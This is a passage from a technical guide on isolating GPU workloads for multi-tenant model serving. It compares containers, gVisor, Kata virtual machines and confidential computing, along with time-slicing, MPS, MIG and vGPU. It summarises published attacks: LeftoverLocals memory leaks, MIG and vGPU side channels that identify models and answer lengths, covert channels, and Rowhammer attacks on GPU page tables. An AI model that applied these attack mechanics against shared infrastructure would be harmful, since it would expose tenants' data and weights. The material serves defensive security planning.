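The IOMMU is essential because a GPU reads and writes main memory without going through the processor's memory checks. A tenant with full control of a GPU could otherwise use it to copy the host's memory or another tenant's. The IOMMU translates every address the GPU uses and blocks any outside the memory registered for the tenant's virtual machine. It controls access to main memory only, and some attacks on the GPU's own memory can get around it.

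The IOMMU can't always separate one device from another. For example, two devices behind the same PCIe bridge may be able to exchange data without going through the IOMMU. Linux puts devices that it can't separate into one IOMMU group, and each group can have only one owner. NVIDIA requires hosts to turn on Access Control Services, a PCIe feature that prevents traffic between devices from bypassing the IOMMU. VFIO also has a mode that works without an IOMMU, but a machine with several tenants should never use it because nothing then limits what the GPU can read.

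The NVIDIA driver has to run inside the virtual machine because CUDA sends its commands there and the host has given up control of the GPU. This also improves security, because an attacker who exploits the driver takes over the virtual machine's kernel rather than the host's.

### Kata Containers

Kata Containers automates GPU passthrough for each pod. According to its documentation, the runtime queries the node's Kubernetes agent to find out which GPU the pod will get, then starts QEMU with that GPU attached. The virtual machine boots from a minimal, distroless file system. A small program called NVRC loads the NVIDIA driver and prepares the GPU, and another program starts the vLLM container.

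When vLLM opens its weights file, the virtual machine's kernel handles the call, though it may need to request the data from the host through a virtual device. vLLM's GPU commands go to the driver in the same virtual machine and from there to the GPU, without passing through a driver on the host.

An attacker needs a flaw in the hypervisor to reach the host. Here the hypervisor is QEMU and KVM, the part of the Linux kernel that runs virtual machines. *Aquifer* (2026), a paper on starting virtual machines quickly, points out that this boundary is much smaller and more stable than the set of system calls open to a container. PwnEscape showed that the boundary isn't perfect. But a malicious image that exploited NVIDIA's container tools would take over only its own virtual machine, because Kata uses those tools inside the virtual machine.

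Each virtual machine also has its own page cache. *TrEnv-X* (2025) treats this as a waste of memory, because virtual machines that run the same program each store a copy of the same files. But separate caches help keep Copy Fail from spreading between pods.

Virtual machines of this kind are often called microVMs. Some microVM software doesn't work with GPUs. Firecracker, which Amazon built for its Lambda service, leaves out support for GPUs and for PCI, the bus that connects them. *Profiling the Energy Consumption of Serverless Functions with Joule Profiler* (2026) explains that this saves memory and start-up time. NVIDIA's version of Kata uses QEMU instead.

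According to NVIDIA's *Deploy with Kata Containers*, the host can't have an NVIDIA driver loaded, and a node prepared for Kata can't run ordinary GPU containers. For Kata deployments, NVIDIA supports only the containerd runtime and doesn't support vGPU, its software for sharing a GPU between virtual machines.

The instructions are less clear about dividing a machine's GPUs. According to them, all of a node's GPUs must go to one Kata virtual machine, but the sample pod requests only one. Kata's documentation lists single-GPU pods as a supported mode for confidential workloads. The example company can probably give one GPU to each pod or all eight to vLLM, but it shouldn't expect support for giving vLLM six and the other team two.

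### A full virtual machine

The company could instead create one long-lived virtual machine for each team and run that team's containers inside it. System calls and GPU commands would take the same routes as in Kata, but all of a team's containers would share one kernel. An intruder in one of the model team's containers could still use Copy Fail against the team's other containers. To reach the other team, the intruder would also need to exploit a flaw in the hypervisor.

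An attacker who breaks out of a virtual machine on a shared host puts every tenant's data at risk. If the virtual machine has the host to itself, the attacker finds no other tenant's data there, but may still find the operator's credentials or a route to other hosts.

| Design | Code that handles the file call | Code that handles the GPU command | What an attacker must defeat to control the host |
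|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | Host's kernel | NVIDIA driver in the host's kernel | The host's kernel, the driver or the container tools |
| gVisor | The Sentry | nvproxy, then the NVIDIA driver in the host's kernel | The Sentry and its seccomp filter, or just the driver |
| Kata Containers | Kernel of the pod's virtual machine | NVIDIA driver in that virtual machine | The hypervisor, or the limits on the GPU |
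| Full virtual machine | Kernel that the team's containers share | NVIDIA driver in that virtual machine | The hypervisor, or the limits on the GPU |

### Protection from the host's operator

In all of these designs, whoever controls the host can read the tenants' memory. That is acceptable to a company that owns its machines, but one that rents them may not want the provider's administrators to be able to copy its fine-tuned weights or its customers' prompts. Confidential computing uses hardware to stop the host from reading the virtual machine's data.

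The processor encrypts the virtual machine's main memory with keys that the hypervisor and host never hold. Intel's version is called TDX, and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs have a matching confidential mode, which extends the protection to the GPU and encrypts data on its way there. Papers differ on whether data in the GPU's own memory is encrypted. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes it as encrypted. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) reports, citing an earlier study of the design, that the GPU blocks outside access to that memory but doesn't encrypt it. The paper's measurements fit this account, because arithmetic on the GPU was almost exactly as fast with confidential mode on as with it off.

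Attestation guards against a host that starts an altered virtual machine to leak its secrets, which encryption alone wouldn't prevent. The processor measures the software that the virtual machine loads at launch and signs the result with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The GPU also produces a signed report. A separate key server, which the customer should control, compares both with the expected values and, if they match, releases a secret such as the key that decrypts the weights. If the host has changed the software, the measurement won't match and the weights stay encrypted.

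Operators have to set up attestation deliberately. A confidential GPU won't accept work until it is set to a "ready" state. This normally happens after successful attestation, but Kata's simplest sample pod uses the setting `nvrc.smi.srs=1` to make the GPU ready without it. A company that copied the sample would have confidential hardware but no proof of what was running on it.

A confidential virtual machine is designed to protect a workload from the host's operator, not from a hostile neighbour. It does help against a neighbour who has already taken over the host, because that attacker then has no more power than the operator. It doesn't stop attacks made through the application it runs. Google Cloud warns that its confidential nodes don't protect against application-level exploits or authorised users with access to the node. The flaw that let callers skip vLLM's API key would work just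 as well in a confidential virtual machine, and an attacker who ran code inside vLLM could read the decrypted prompts. Attestation would still succeed, because the vulnerable version of vLLM is the software the customer meant to run.

### What the boundaries cost

It is uncertain how much gVisor slows model inference. Its developers call the overhead for GPU work negligible, which is plausible because nvproxy does little to each command. But gVisor's *Performance Guide* gives results for ordinary programs on servers with an old generation of Intel processor, not for a model on a modern GPU. *Kata Containers vs gVisor*, from the hosting company Northflank, puts the slowdown at 10% to 30% for programs that read and write a lot of data. A model server does most of its reading when it loads the weights, so gVisor would probably slow start-up more than answers.

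The most detailed measurements from 2026 are of confidential mode. They compare a confidential virtual machine with an ordinary one on the same hardware, so they exclude the overhead of using a virtual machine at all. In this table, the H100 result comes from *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025), the B200 results from Asad and Grunseid, and the B300 results from Yin and Wang.

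| GPUs and software | Model and workload | Throughput lost in confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| One B200, standard SGLang | Qwen3-8B, 64 requests at once | 39% |
| One B200, patched SGLang | Qwen2.5-72B, 1 to 32 requests at once | Under 1% |
| Eight B200s, patched SGLang | MiniMax-M2.7, 32 requests at once, long answers | About 3% |
| B300, standard vLLM | Qwen3.6-27B, 128 requests at once | 21% |
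| B300, vLLM with one setting changed | The same | 9% |
| B300, vLLM | Gemma-4-26B, a mixture-of-experts model | 28% |
| B300, light load | GPT-OSS-120B, about 1.2 requests a second | 1% |
| One H100 | Several models taking turns on the GPU | 31% to 41% |

Almost all of the loss comes from communication. The GPU can't read the virtual machine's encrypted memory, so the driver has to encrypt each piece of data again and place it in a shared area of memory called a bounce buffer, where the GPU can collect it. Every command that the processor sends to the GPU also takes longer. Asad and Grunseid measured about 12 microseconds extra per command and tested whether this explained a real slowdown. vLLM 0.22, serving Qwen3.5-9B on one B200, sends about 185 commands for each step of text generation:

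185 × 12 microseconds ≈ 2.2 milliseconds

In a test with only eight requests at a time, the delay was 2.28 milliseconds per step, which cut throughput by a third, from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens a second. Larger batches take longer per step but need about the same number of commands, so the delay makes up a smaller share of each step. The researchers expect a loss of about 15% at the batch sizes a busy server would use.

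The largest slowdowns come from software that overlaps other work with GPU computation. SGLang normally copies finished tokens back to the CPU while the GPU starts the next step. In confidential mode, that copy blocks the whole program and leaves the GPU idle. A patch that moves the copying to a separate worker removed nearly all of the 39% loss. vLLM has a similar feature, and Yin and Wang found that turning it off with `--no-async-scheduling` raised throughput from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens a second, compared with 4,522 in an ordinary virtual machine.

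They also wrote a 30-line patch for vLLM that works like the one for SGLang. With 512 requests at once, the patch raised throughput from 5,026 to 5,518 tokens a second, compared with 6,020 on the ordinary virtual machine. It recovered about half of the loss and brought vLLM to 92% of its normal speed. In their abstract, they say the patch recovers up to 92% of the loss, but their figures don't support that.

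Models that span several GPUs lose further performance because Blackwell GPUs encrypt the traffic between them. The loss is largest when prompts are long and answers short. For MiniMax-M2.7 on eight B200s, it was about 14% with answers of 256 tokens but only about 1% with 2,048 tokens. Training, which involves constant traffic between GPUs, lost 10% to 13%.

Both Blackwell studies come from companies that work on confidential computing, Confidential.ai and Phala, and NVIDIA advertises up to 98% of normal inference speed. The low overhead figures are probably achievable, since the studies explain what causes the slowdown, but they depend on patches and settings that a standard installation may lack. Most of the B300 results come from single runs, so small differences between them mean little.

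Isolation can slow start-up more than steady operation. Northflank estimates that Kata's extra kernel adds 150 to 300 milliseconds, which is trivial for a server that takes minutes to load a model. Confidential mode can add much more. In Yin and Wang's test, vLLM's default method took 287 seconds to load GPT-OSS-120B onto a confidential B300. Loading with eight threads took 57 seconds, and a purpose-built loader, already warmed up, took 8.4 seconds. All three tests used confidential mode, so they don't measure how much slower it is than an ordinary virtual machine.

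Slow loading also explains the poor H100 result. Martínez Ibarra and colleagues repeatedly swapped models in and out of one GPU's memory, so encrypted transfers took up much of the time. A company that keeps one model loaded all day avoids most of this delay.

Confidential pods in Kata also download their container image inside the virtual machine, so that the host can't tamper with it. For an image as large as vLLM's, this can take longer than the two minutes Kubernetes usually allows for starting a container. Kata's developers recommend raising the limit, and their NVIDIA configuration allows 20 minutes. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure how long attestation takes.

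Confidential mode takes up little GPU memory, reserving 700 MB of a B200's 183 GB. It uses more main memory, because the host can't merge identical data from different confidential virtual machines and has trouble reclaiming memory that they no longer need. *Performance Study of Serverless Workloads in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) notes that this hurts memory-heavy work such as inference most. The effect would be small for the example company, which would run only a few virtual machines.

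### Which GPUs support confidential mode

NVIDIA's confidential version of Kata became generally available in 2026. The table shows the support listed in NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for version 1.0.0. It also includes the B300, which a later edition lists as added in version 1.1.0.

| GPU | One GPU in a confidential virtual machine | Several GPUs in one confidential virtual machine |
|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | Yes | Yes, in Protected PCIe mode |
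| B200 and B300 | Yes | Yes, with encrypted links between GPUs |
| RTX PRO 6000 | Yes | Not listed |

Protected PCIe gives one tenant all eight GPUs in a machine and the four switches that connect them. Traffic over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs, isn't encrypted in this mode, so keeping it private depends on nobody else using those switches. Blackwell GPUs encrypt that traffic, so the tenant doesn't have to trust the switches with readable data.

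Every GPU on the host has to be in confidential mode, and a virtual machine that uses more than one GPU must be given all of them. This could be expensive for the example company. Asad and Grunseid found that MiniMax-M2.7 ran on four B200s at 94% of its eight-GPU speed, so four GPUs would be enough, but the other team couldn't use the remaining four in this set-up.

The hardware allows finer divisions than NVIDIA's Kubernetes release supports. Yin and Wang divided an eight-GPU B300 machine into groups and ran two confidential virtual machines at once, each with access only to its own pair of GPUs. Data moved between the GPUs in a pair at 510 GB a second. With NVLink turned off, traffic between GPUs fell back to an ordinary network connection at about 10 MB a second, far too slow for a model that spans several GPUs. A software bug prevented them from testing computation across all eight GPUs.

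Their tests also exposed a gap in attestation. Fabric Manager, a program on the host, decides which GPUs the switches connect, but tenants can't verify the program or the routes it has set. Tenants with several GPUs therefore have to trust the operator for both. This doesn't affect tenants with a single GPU, because they don't use the switches.

Cloud services offer fewer options. Google Cloud's *Create a Confidential VM instance with GPU* lists H100s with Intel TDX and, in preview, RTX PRO 6000s with AMD SEV. According to its *Supported configurations*, these virtual machines can't be clustered for work that spans several machines, so the largest models won't fit.

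Neither MIG partitions nor vGPU works in confidential mode, according to NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations*. In the forum thread *MIG + Confidential Computing*, a user cites an NVIDIA presentation that shows several confidential virtual machines sharing one H100 through MIG, but the reply is that NVIDIA doesn't currently support this. A company that wants protection from the host's operator therefore has to give each tenant at least one whole GPU.

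## Sharing one GPU between workloads

Many jobs are too small to keep a whole GPU busy. The example company might want to run a small model and the other team's data-processing job on the same GPU. Linux namespaces and control groups don't divide a GPU's memory or computing time, so the company has to rely on the GPU and NVIDIA's software to keep the two jobs apart.

A data-centre GPU has dozens of compute units that do the arithmetic. They read from the GPU's own memory through several memory channels, and the L2 cache stores recently used data for faster access. Another cache, the translation lookaside buffer (TLB), stores recent translations of virtual addresses into physical ones. Time-slicing, Multi-Process Service, Multi-Instance GPU and virtual GPUs divide these parts differently.

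### Time-slicing

By default, an NVIDIA GPU runs one program at a time and switches rapidly between those that are waiting. A Kubernetes administrator can use this to offer one GPU as if it were four and give each to a different pod. NVIDIA's *Time-Slicing GPUs in Kubernetes* explains that the GPU divides its time equally among all the processes using it. A pod therefore gets more time if it starts more processes, but not if it requests two of the four GPUs.

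The same guide warns that the pods have no memory or fault isolation from one another. The memory warning seems to be mainly about capacity. NVIDIA's *Concepts*, a guide to MIG, says that each program on a GPU has its own address space, so it can't read another program's data just by trying different addresses. But time-slicing reserves no memory for any pod, so one team's job could use so much that the other's fails. NVIDIA's two guides conflict on faults, because *Concepts* lists fault isolation as a property of every GPU program. It is safer to assume that a crash in one pod can affect the others.

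AWS's *Use time-slicing with NVIDIA GPUs on Amazon EKS* recommends time-slicing for jobs that use the GPU lightly, such as model servers that are idle between requests.

### Multi-Process Service

Time-slicing wastes capacity when a program uses only a few compute units during its turn. With Multi-Process Service (MPS), several programs send their work through one server process, and the GPU runs it simultaneously. An administrator can limit each program's memory and its share of the compute units. NVIDIA's *When to Use MPS* notes that the compute limit doesn't reserve any units, so work from two programs may still run on the same one. All programs also share the cache and memory channels.

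*TunneLs for Bootlegging* (Zhang, Allen and colleagues, 2023) advised against MPS for tenants who distrust each other because it neither separated address spaces nor contained errors. NVIDIA's documentation now describes a fully isolated address space for every program, but errors are still not contained. A serious GPU fault in one program stops all the programs on that GPU and can also stop programs on other GPUs. If program A uses the first GPU, program B uses the first and second, and program C uses only the second, a fault in A stops C as well as B.

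Stopping a program abruptly is risky too, because its unfinished GPU work can make other programs on the same GPU hang or can corrupt their results. Kubernetes may abruptly stop a container that exceeds its main-memory limit.

MPS normally serves one Linux user at a time and makes others wait. A multi-user mode removes the wait by treating every user's programs as if root had started them, and NVIDIA advises using it only where isolation between users doesn't matter. On some Blackwell GPUs, MPS can split each GPU into two smaller devices, but NVIDIA says this split doesn't strictly isolate memory or performance. MPS is therefore best for programs that belong to one team.

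### Multi-Instance GPU

Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), which the vLLM project used to make its 56 test slices, divides the hardware itself. An A100 with 40 GB of memory has eight memory slices and seven compute slices, which the administrator combines into partitions of fixed sizes. The smallest has 5 GB of memory and a seventh of the compute units. A larger one has 20 GB and three-sevenths, and two of these fit on one GPU. The administrator can change the division only while the GPU is idle.

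Each partition has its own part of the L2 cache and its own memory channels, and a fault in one doesn't stop the others. NVIDIA promises "separate and isolated paths through the entire memory system". However, the partitions share a PCIe connection to the host, and researchers have found other exceptions to this isolation.

Dividing a partition again weakens the separation. NVIDIA calls the main partitions GPU instances and their subdivisions compute instances. Compute instances within one GPU instance have separate compute units but share memory and cache, so tenants who distrust each other need separate GPU instances. Pods can also share a partition by time-slicing, but they get no more protection from each other than time-slicing provides on a whole GPU.

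### Virtual GPUs

NVIDIA's vGPU software lets several virtual machines use one GPU. A manager program on the host reserves a fixed amount of GPU memory for each virtual machine, which appears to have its own GPU. NVIDIA's *Overview* describes three modes. In the time-sliced mode, the virtual machines take turns using all the compute units. In the MIG-backed mode, each virtual machine has its own MIG partition and they all run at once. The third mode, available on only two RTX PRO models, lets several virtual machines take turns within one partition.

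NVIDIA describes memory and fault isolation as strong in both main modes. Each tenant also has its own Linux kernel, as with other virtual machines. However, vGPU needs NVIDIA's manager on the host, and an attacker might find a flaw in it. A host that passes whole GPUs through to virtual machines doesn't need the manager.

This table compares the methods. The vGPU column is for the time-sliced mode, since the MIG-backed mode divides the GPU as MIG does.

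| | Time-slicing | MPS | MIG | Time-sliced vGPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Address spaces | Separate | Separate | Separate | Separate |
| Memory capacity | Common | Common, with optional limits | Fixed share each | Fixed share each |
| Compute units | All, in turns | Common, with optional limits | Separate | All, in turns |
| L2 cache and memory channels | Common | Common | Separate | Common |
| Effect of a serious fault | May reach other pods | Stops every program on the GPU | Stays in the partition | Stays in the virtual machine |
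| Linux kernel | Common to all containers | Common to all containers | Common to all containers, unless they run in virtual machines | Separate |
| Most users of one GPU | Set by the administrator | 60 by default | 7 | Limited by memory |

### Data left behind in GPU memory

Separate address spaces don't protect a program's data if the GPU reassigns its memory to another program without clearing it. In January 2024 the security company Trail of Bits disclosed such a flaw, LeftoverLocals (CVE-2023-4969). It affected local memory, a small, fast area in each compute unit where programs keep the data they are working on. An attacker's program could read data the previous program had left there.

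Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* (2024) reports the flaw in GPUs from AMD, Apple and Qualcomm. Some Imagination GPUs had it too. CERT/CC says the researchers didn't observe it on NVIDIA GPUs. According to ITPro, NVIDIA and Intel were already clearing local memory between uses.

The researchers demonstrated the attack on llama.cpp, running a 7-billion-parameter language model on an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT. The GPU leaked about 5.5 MB each time it ran one of the model's operations, or about 181 MB per query. SC Media reports that this was enough to reconstruct the model's answers with high precision. LeftoverLocals is more serious than the timing leaks that researchers have since found in NVIDIA's GPUs because the attacker obtained the text itself.

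The fixes vary by manufacturer:

- **Apple** had patched devices with its A17 and M3 processors by the time of the disclosure. Tom's Hardware's *Graphics card flaw enables data theft in AMD, Apple, and Qualcomm chips* noted that the company hadn't clarified the position of some older devices.
- **Qualcomm** released new firmware for some of its devices.
- **AMD** created an operating mode that stops programs from running in parallel and clears registers between them, according to AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks*.

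Administrators have to turn on AMD's protection themselves. The Linux kernel documentation's *AMDGPU Process Isolation* describes a mode that runs programs one after another and clears both local memory and registers between them. On GPUs that support partitions, administrators can turn it on for individual partitions. AMD's *Uninitialized GPU Register Access*, a bulletin about a related leak, describes what appears to be the same mode. It is off by default, and AMD expects it to slow down GPUs that would otherwise run several programs at once. AMD began releasing the necessary drivers in May 2024, but the host driver for its MI210 data-centre GPU did not arrive until June 2025.

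AMD GPUs could also leak data between processes through global memory, the GPU's large main memory. AMD's *CROSS-PROCESS GPU MEMORY DISCLOSURE* lists the fix in Linux kernel 6.10. A company that shares AMD GPUs between tenants should check the kernel version and the isolation setting separately.

Developers could in theory protect themselves by clearing local memory at the end of each GPU operation. Trail of Bits warns that the compiler may remove the clearing instructions because the program never uses the cleared memory again. Few tools exist for checking compiled GPU code, so a developer might not notice the removal.

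### How launches leak between MIG partitions

A side channel lets an attacker spy on a victim through timing or other physical effects. It usually reveals metadata, such as which model is running, but not the model's weights or the text of its answers. In a covert channel, two programs cooperate to pass data across a boundary meant to block it. Covert channels can carry any data, but the attacker must already have a program on the victim's side.

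MIG should prevent most side channels that use the L2 cache, because tenants have separate caches and can't push out each other's data. *Behind Bars* (Gu, Levine and colleagues, 2026) tested this on an H100. Ordinary reads and writes in one partition had no measurable effect on another partition's cache, but memory barriers did. These instructions make a program's earlier memory operations finish before later ones begin.

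The researchers ran a program that only counted upwards in one partition and a program that constantly issued barriers in another. NVIDIA's profiling tool should have recorded almost no barriers for the counting program. It recorded about 194,000, compared with fewer than 1,000 when the second partition was idle. A barrier in one partition apparently triggers work in every partition's caches.

Most tenants can't use the profiling tool because it needs special privileges, so the researchers looked for timing effects instead. Barriers slightly slowed ordinary loads (reads from memory) in the neighbouring partition, but individual measurements varied too much to be useful. One special load instruction gave much steadier results. When thousands of copies ran at once, it took around 1,600 clock cycles, and about 0.7% longer if the neighbour was busy. An attacker can run these loads continuously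 without special privileges and watch for small delays.

On an H100, these delays reveal when the neighbour launches work, because every launch causes barriers. A GPU program runs as a series of short functions called kernels (unrelated to the Linux kernel). One run of GPT-Neo 1.3B, a small language model, launches about 19,000 of them. Models differ in which operations they perform and in what order, and some operations take longer than others, so each model has its own pattern of launch times.

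To test whether an attacker could recognise a model this way, Gu and colleagues recorded 300 three-second traces of the delays for each of 20 models, using varied prompts. They trained a small neural network on some traces and tested it on others. The network's average F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false identifications, was 94.28%. Random guessing would have scored about 5%.

The delays also revealed how long an answer was. Launches come closer together once the model has processed the prompt and begun to generate tokens, so an attacker can see when the answer starts and stops. For GPT-Neo answers of 30 to 100 tokens, the researchers worked out the exact number of tokens 97.4% of the time. Prompt lengths were harder to estimate for some models, such as Llama-3.2 1B, which processed prompts too quickly. Both lengths together can suggest the kind of task, since a summary request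 usually has a long prompt and a short answer.

### When the MIG attack works

The results depend on several conditions:

- **Access:** The attacker needs a partition on the same GPU as the victim, but no special privileges and no flaw in the victim's software.
- **Preparation:** The attacker must have recorded the victim's model beforehand. The test doesn't show what would happen with a model outside the list of 20.
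- **One request at a time:** If the server processes several requests together, the attacker can see roughly when answers end but can't reliably match a length to a prompt.
- **Little other activity:** Launches in a third partition add noise. With two other busy workloads, the covert channel based on the same effect slowed to about half of its normal speed, but it still worked.
- **The right GPU:** The H200 behaved like the H100. On the older A100 and A30, launches don't cause barriers, so the attack on language models failed, although deliberate barriers still carried messages.

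Changing the driver or CUDA version made no difference. The researchers argue that MIG partitions commonly process one request at a time because people use them for light workloads. That is plausible for an internal tool, but the example company's vLLM server would often process several customers' requests together, which would hide most individual lengths. An attacker also gains nothing by identifying the model if the company already tells its customers which one it uses.

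Tenants can defend themselves in two ways, but both require substantial resources or effort. A tenant with two partitions can issue random barriers from one to disguise the launches in the other. Developers can also combine many short GPU functions into fewer long ones, but this takes a lot of work, especially when the functions come from NVIDIA's closed-source libraries.

Gu and colleagues reported the problem to NVIDIA on 30 June 2025. NVIDIA asked them to keep it confidential for three months and lifted the restriction on 13 October. It gave no details of any fix for the H100 generation, but said that Blackwell GPUs have stronger isolation, which makes the signal harder to separate from noise. The researchers didn't test a Blackwell GPU, so the size of the improvement is unknown. They also informed AMD, whose MI300X has a similar partitioning feature that they couldn't test. AMD planned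 to advise customers to follow its existing guidance on side channels.

### Sending data between MIG partitions

In 2023, Zhang and colleagues found the first known covert channel between MIG partitions. On A100-generation GPUs, all partitions shared the last-level TLB, which caches address translations. A program in one partition could send a signal by filling the TLB with its own translations, and a program in another partition could detect the signal because its translations took longer. On Puzl Cloud, a commercial service that rented out MIG partitions, the researchers sent 31 kilobits per second with about 99.8% accuracy. The channel still carried more than 25 kilobits per second while a victim program was training a neural network.

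The channel in *Behind Bars* is slower, with a maximum of 1.57 kilobits per second on an H100. These speeds determine what an attacker could steal:

| Data | At 1.57 kilobits per second | At 31 kilobits per second |
|---|---|---|
| A 40-character access token | 0.2 seconds | 0.01 seconds |
| A 6 KB answer, about 1,000 words | 31 seconds | 1.5 seconds |
| 16 GB of model weights | About 2.6 years | About 48 days |

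A covert channel between partitions is therefore a realistic way to steal passwords or prompts, but a poor way to steal a whole model. If a malicious Python package were running inside the vLLM container and a network policy blocked its connections to the internet, it could still pass customers' prompts through the GPU to a program in another partition. The attacker would need both a program inside vLLM and a partition on the same GPU, so keeping malicious packages out of the image would also stop this attack.

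Zhang and colleagues reported the TLB side channel to NVIDIA in October 2022 and had received no substantive reply by the time they published. According to Gu and colleagues, NVIDIA has since documented that it closed the channel in the H100 generation.

Information can also leak between MIG partitions through the PCIe connection to the host. *Veiled Pathways* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) showed that one partition can detect how heavily another is using the connection, and demonstrated a covert channel based on this effect. The effect is less useful for spying on a model server, because a server whose model fits in GPU memory sends little over PCIe after loading the weights. Under MPS, the paper also reports leaks through the GPU's video encoders and decoders and through changes in its memory speed.

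### Attacks on virtual GPUs and time-slicing

Two other attacks published in 2026 exploit GPUs that switch between tenants. The isolation boundaries differ from MIG's, but attackers again recover mostly metadata.

In *Exploiting TLBs in Virtualized GPUs for Cross-VM Side-Channel Attacks*, Jin, Guo and Zhang attacked time-sliced vGPUs. The GPU doesn't clear its TLB when it switches between virtual machines, so an attacker can fill the TLB, wait for the victim's turn, then check which of its translations the victim has displaced. On an NVIDIA A10, the researchers used this to identify with 91% accuracy which of 100 websites someone was viewing on a virtual desktop. They had trained their classifier on a different virtual machine, as a real attacker would. They could also tell whether an opponent in the video game Counter-Strike 2 was hiding in a particular place.

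The researchers ran the full attacks on their own server, dividing the A10 in the same way as one of Microsoft Azure's services. Timing measurements also indicated that Azure and another provider, Vultr, used the same scheduling policy, in which virtual machines compete for GPU time. The researchers didn't test a language model. A model server uses the GPU very differently from a web browser, so the 91% figure doesn't show how well an attacker could identify models.

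NVIDIA decided that the problem was "not a bug", but told the researchers that newer GPUs would isolate the TLB better. NVIDIA could also change the vGPU software to clear the TLB whenever the GPU switches between virtual machines. Each virtual machine would then have to rebuild its address translations at the start of every turn, which the researchers think might be too slow for commercial use.

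*TIMESLICE-SANDWICH*, by Kim, Lim and colleagues, describes a timing attack that doesn't depend on a particular cache. Their program runs an empty loop on the GPU and times it. If the GPU switches to another program before the loop finishes, the extra time shows how long the other program ran. They used the pattern of these delays to identify which of 20 neural networks another user was training, with an average F1 score of 94.40% across three generations of GPU. They also identified websites in Chrome, and turning on MPS didn't prevent this.

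Other programs interfere with this attack more seriously. The F1 score for neural networks fell to 85.87% when the number of background workloads stayed fixed, and to as low as 50.16% when it varied a lot. The researchers tested models during training, which repeats the same steps for hours. A model server's pattern depends on its customers' requests, so identifying its model might be harder.

The table sorts the main attacks by what an attacker gains.

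| Attack | Sharing method | What the attacker gets | Main obstacle for the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeftoverLocals, Trail of Bits | Programs taking turns on some non-NVIDIA GPUs | Text of a model's answers | Patches and AMD's isolation mode |
| TLB channel, Zhang and colleagues | MIG on the A100's generation | Any data that a malicious program sends | Needs a program on the victim's side |
| Barrier side channel, Gu and colleagues | MIG on the H100 and H200 | Model's identity, answer lengths | Servers that process many requests together |
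| TLB side channel, Jin and colleagues | Time-sliced vGPU on the A10 | Websites viewed, positions in a game | Needs a virtual machine on the same GPU |
| Scheduling side channel, Kim and colleagues | Time-slicing, with or without MPS | Model in training, websites viewed | Other programs on the GPU |

None of the side channels on NVIDIA GPUs revealed a prompt, an answer or a model's weights. Rowhammer attacks on GPU memory can let an attacker alter another workload's data, which the side channels do not allow.

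Every attack in the table requires the attacker to run a program on the victim's GPU. An intruder in the other team's web application couldn't use any of them from there, because that container has no GPU access. The intruder would first have to take over the data-processing job or start a new pod with GPU access, which is another reason to limit who can create pods.

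## Dedicating a whole GPU to one workload

If each tenant has its own GPU, a neighbour can no longer mount side-channel attacks like the one by Jin and colleagues, which depend on sharing the chip. But tenants with separate GPUs can still share a kernel, a driver and the links between GPUs. A dedicated GPU can mean any of three arrangements:

- **Reserved by Kubernetes.** A pod requests a GPU, and Kubernetes gives that GPU to no other pod until the first one ends, provided the administrator hasn't turned on time-slicing. The host's NVIDIA driver still controls every GPU on the node. A `privileged` container can ignore the reservation, because it can open the device files of all the node's GPUs.
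- **Passed through to a virtual machine.** The tenant has its own kernel and its own driver. It shares the hypervisor with other tenants, and usually the machine's PCIe and NVLink connections.
- **Part of a machine reserved for one tenant.** The tenant has all the GPUs, processors and memory. It shares only the network and whatever system the operator uses to manage the machines.

The table shows which dangers from other tenants each arrangement removes.

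| Danger | Reserved by Kubernetes | Passed through | Whole machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing leaks inside the GPU | Removed | Removed | Removed |
| Another tenant's GPU fault | Removed, unless the node has to restart | Removed, unless the node has to restart | Removed |
| Flaws in the host's kernel or GPU driver | Remain | Attacker must also defeat the hypervisor or the limits on the GPU | Removed |
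| Leaks over NVLink or PCIe | Possible | Possible | Removed |
| Data or settings left by the previous tenant | Possible | Possible | Possible |

The Kubernetes reservation is the cheapest of the three and the easiest to overrate. Research on Rowhammer since 2025 shows why.

### How Rowhammer reached GPUs

Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge, in cells arranged in rows. Opening a row to read it slightly disturbs the charge in nearby rows. This normally does no harm, because the chip refreshes every row many times a second. But a program that opens the same row thousands of times between refreshes can drain a neighbouring cell until its bit flips. The program has then changed memory it has no permission to write. Modern chips track heavily used rows and refresh their neighbours early, so attackers also open decoy rows to make the chip track the wrong ones.

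Researchers had known about Rowhammer in ordinary computer memory for a decade before anyone showed it on a separate graphics card. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) tested an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 GB of GDDR6 memory that cloud providers also rent out. Testing four memory banks (the sections into which a chip divides its rows) for 30 hours each produced eight bit flips in total. Causing a flip took at least 12,300 activations of one row within a refresh period of 23 milliseconds.

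Even a single bit flip could ruin a model. Many models store each weight as a 16-bit number, and changing the top bit of the exponent makes a small weight enormous. In tests on five image-recognition models, one flip cut accuracy from between 57% and 80% to about 0.1%. Getting nearly the full effect took at most eight attempts.

That attack required the attacker and victim to share a time-sliced GPU, with their data in the same memory banks. The victim also had to use a memory manager that immediately reuses freed memory, so that the attacker could get a model weight stored in a weak memory cell. Giving each tenant its own GPU would have prevented the attack.

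### From a program's own GPU to the host

The later attacks don't need a victim on the GPU. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) targeted the GPU's page tables, which record where each program's data is in physical memory. NVIDIA GPUs keep these tables in their own memory, alongside ordinary data. The researchers flipped a bit in one of the page table entries for their own program, so that the entry pointed to another page table. The program could then edit its own table and read or write any part of the GPU's memory.

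On a shared GPU, the attack let the researchers steal other programs' data. They recovered a secret key from NVIDIA's cuPQC encryption library in 44 of 1,000 key exchanges, and copied weights from a running language-model server. They also changed one instruction in cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for matrix arithmetic, which cut the accuracy of five image models to 0.1%. Checking the models' weights would not have revealed the change.

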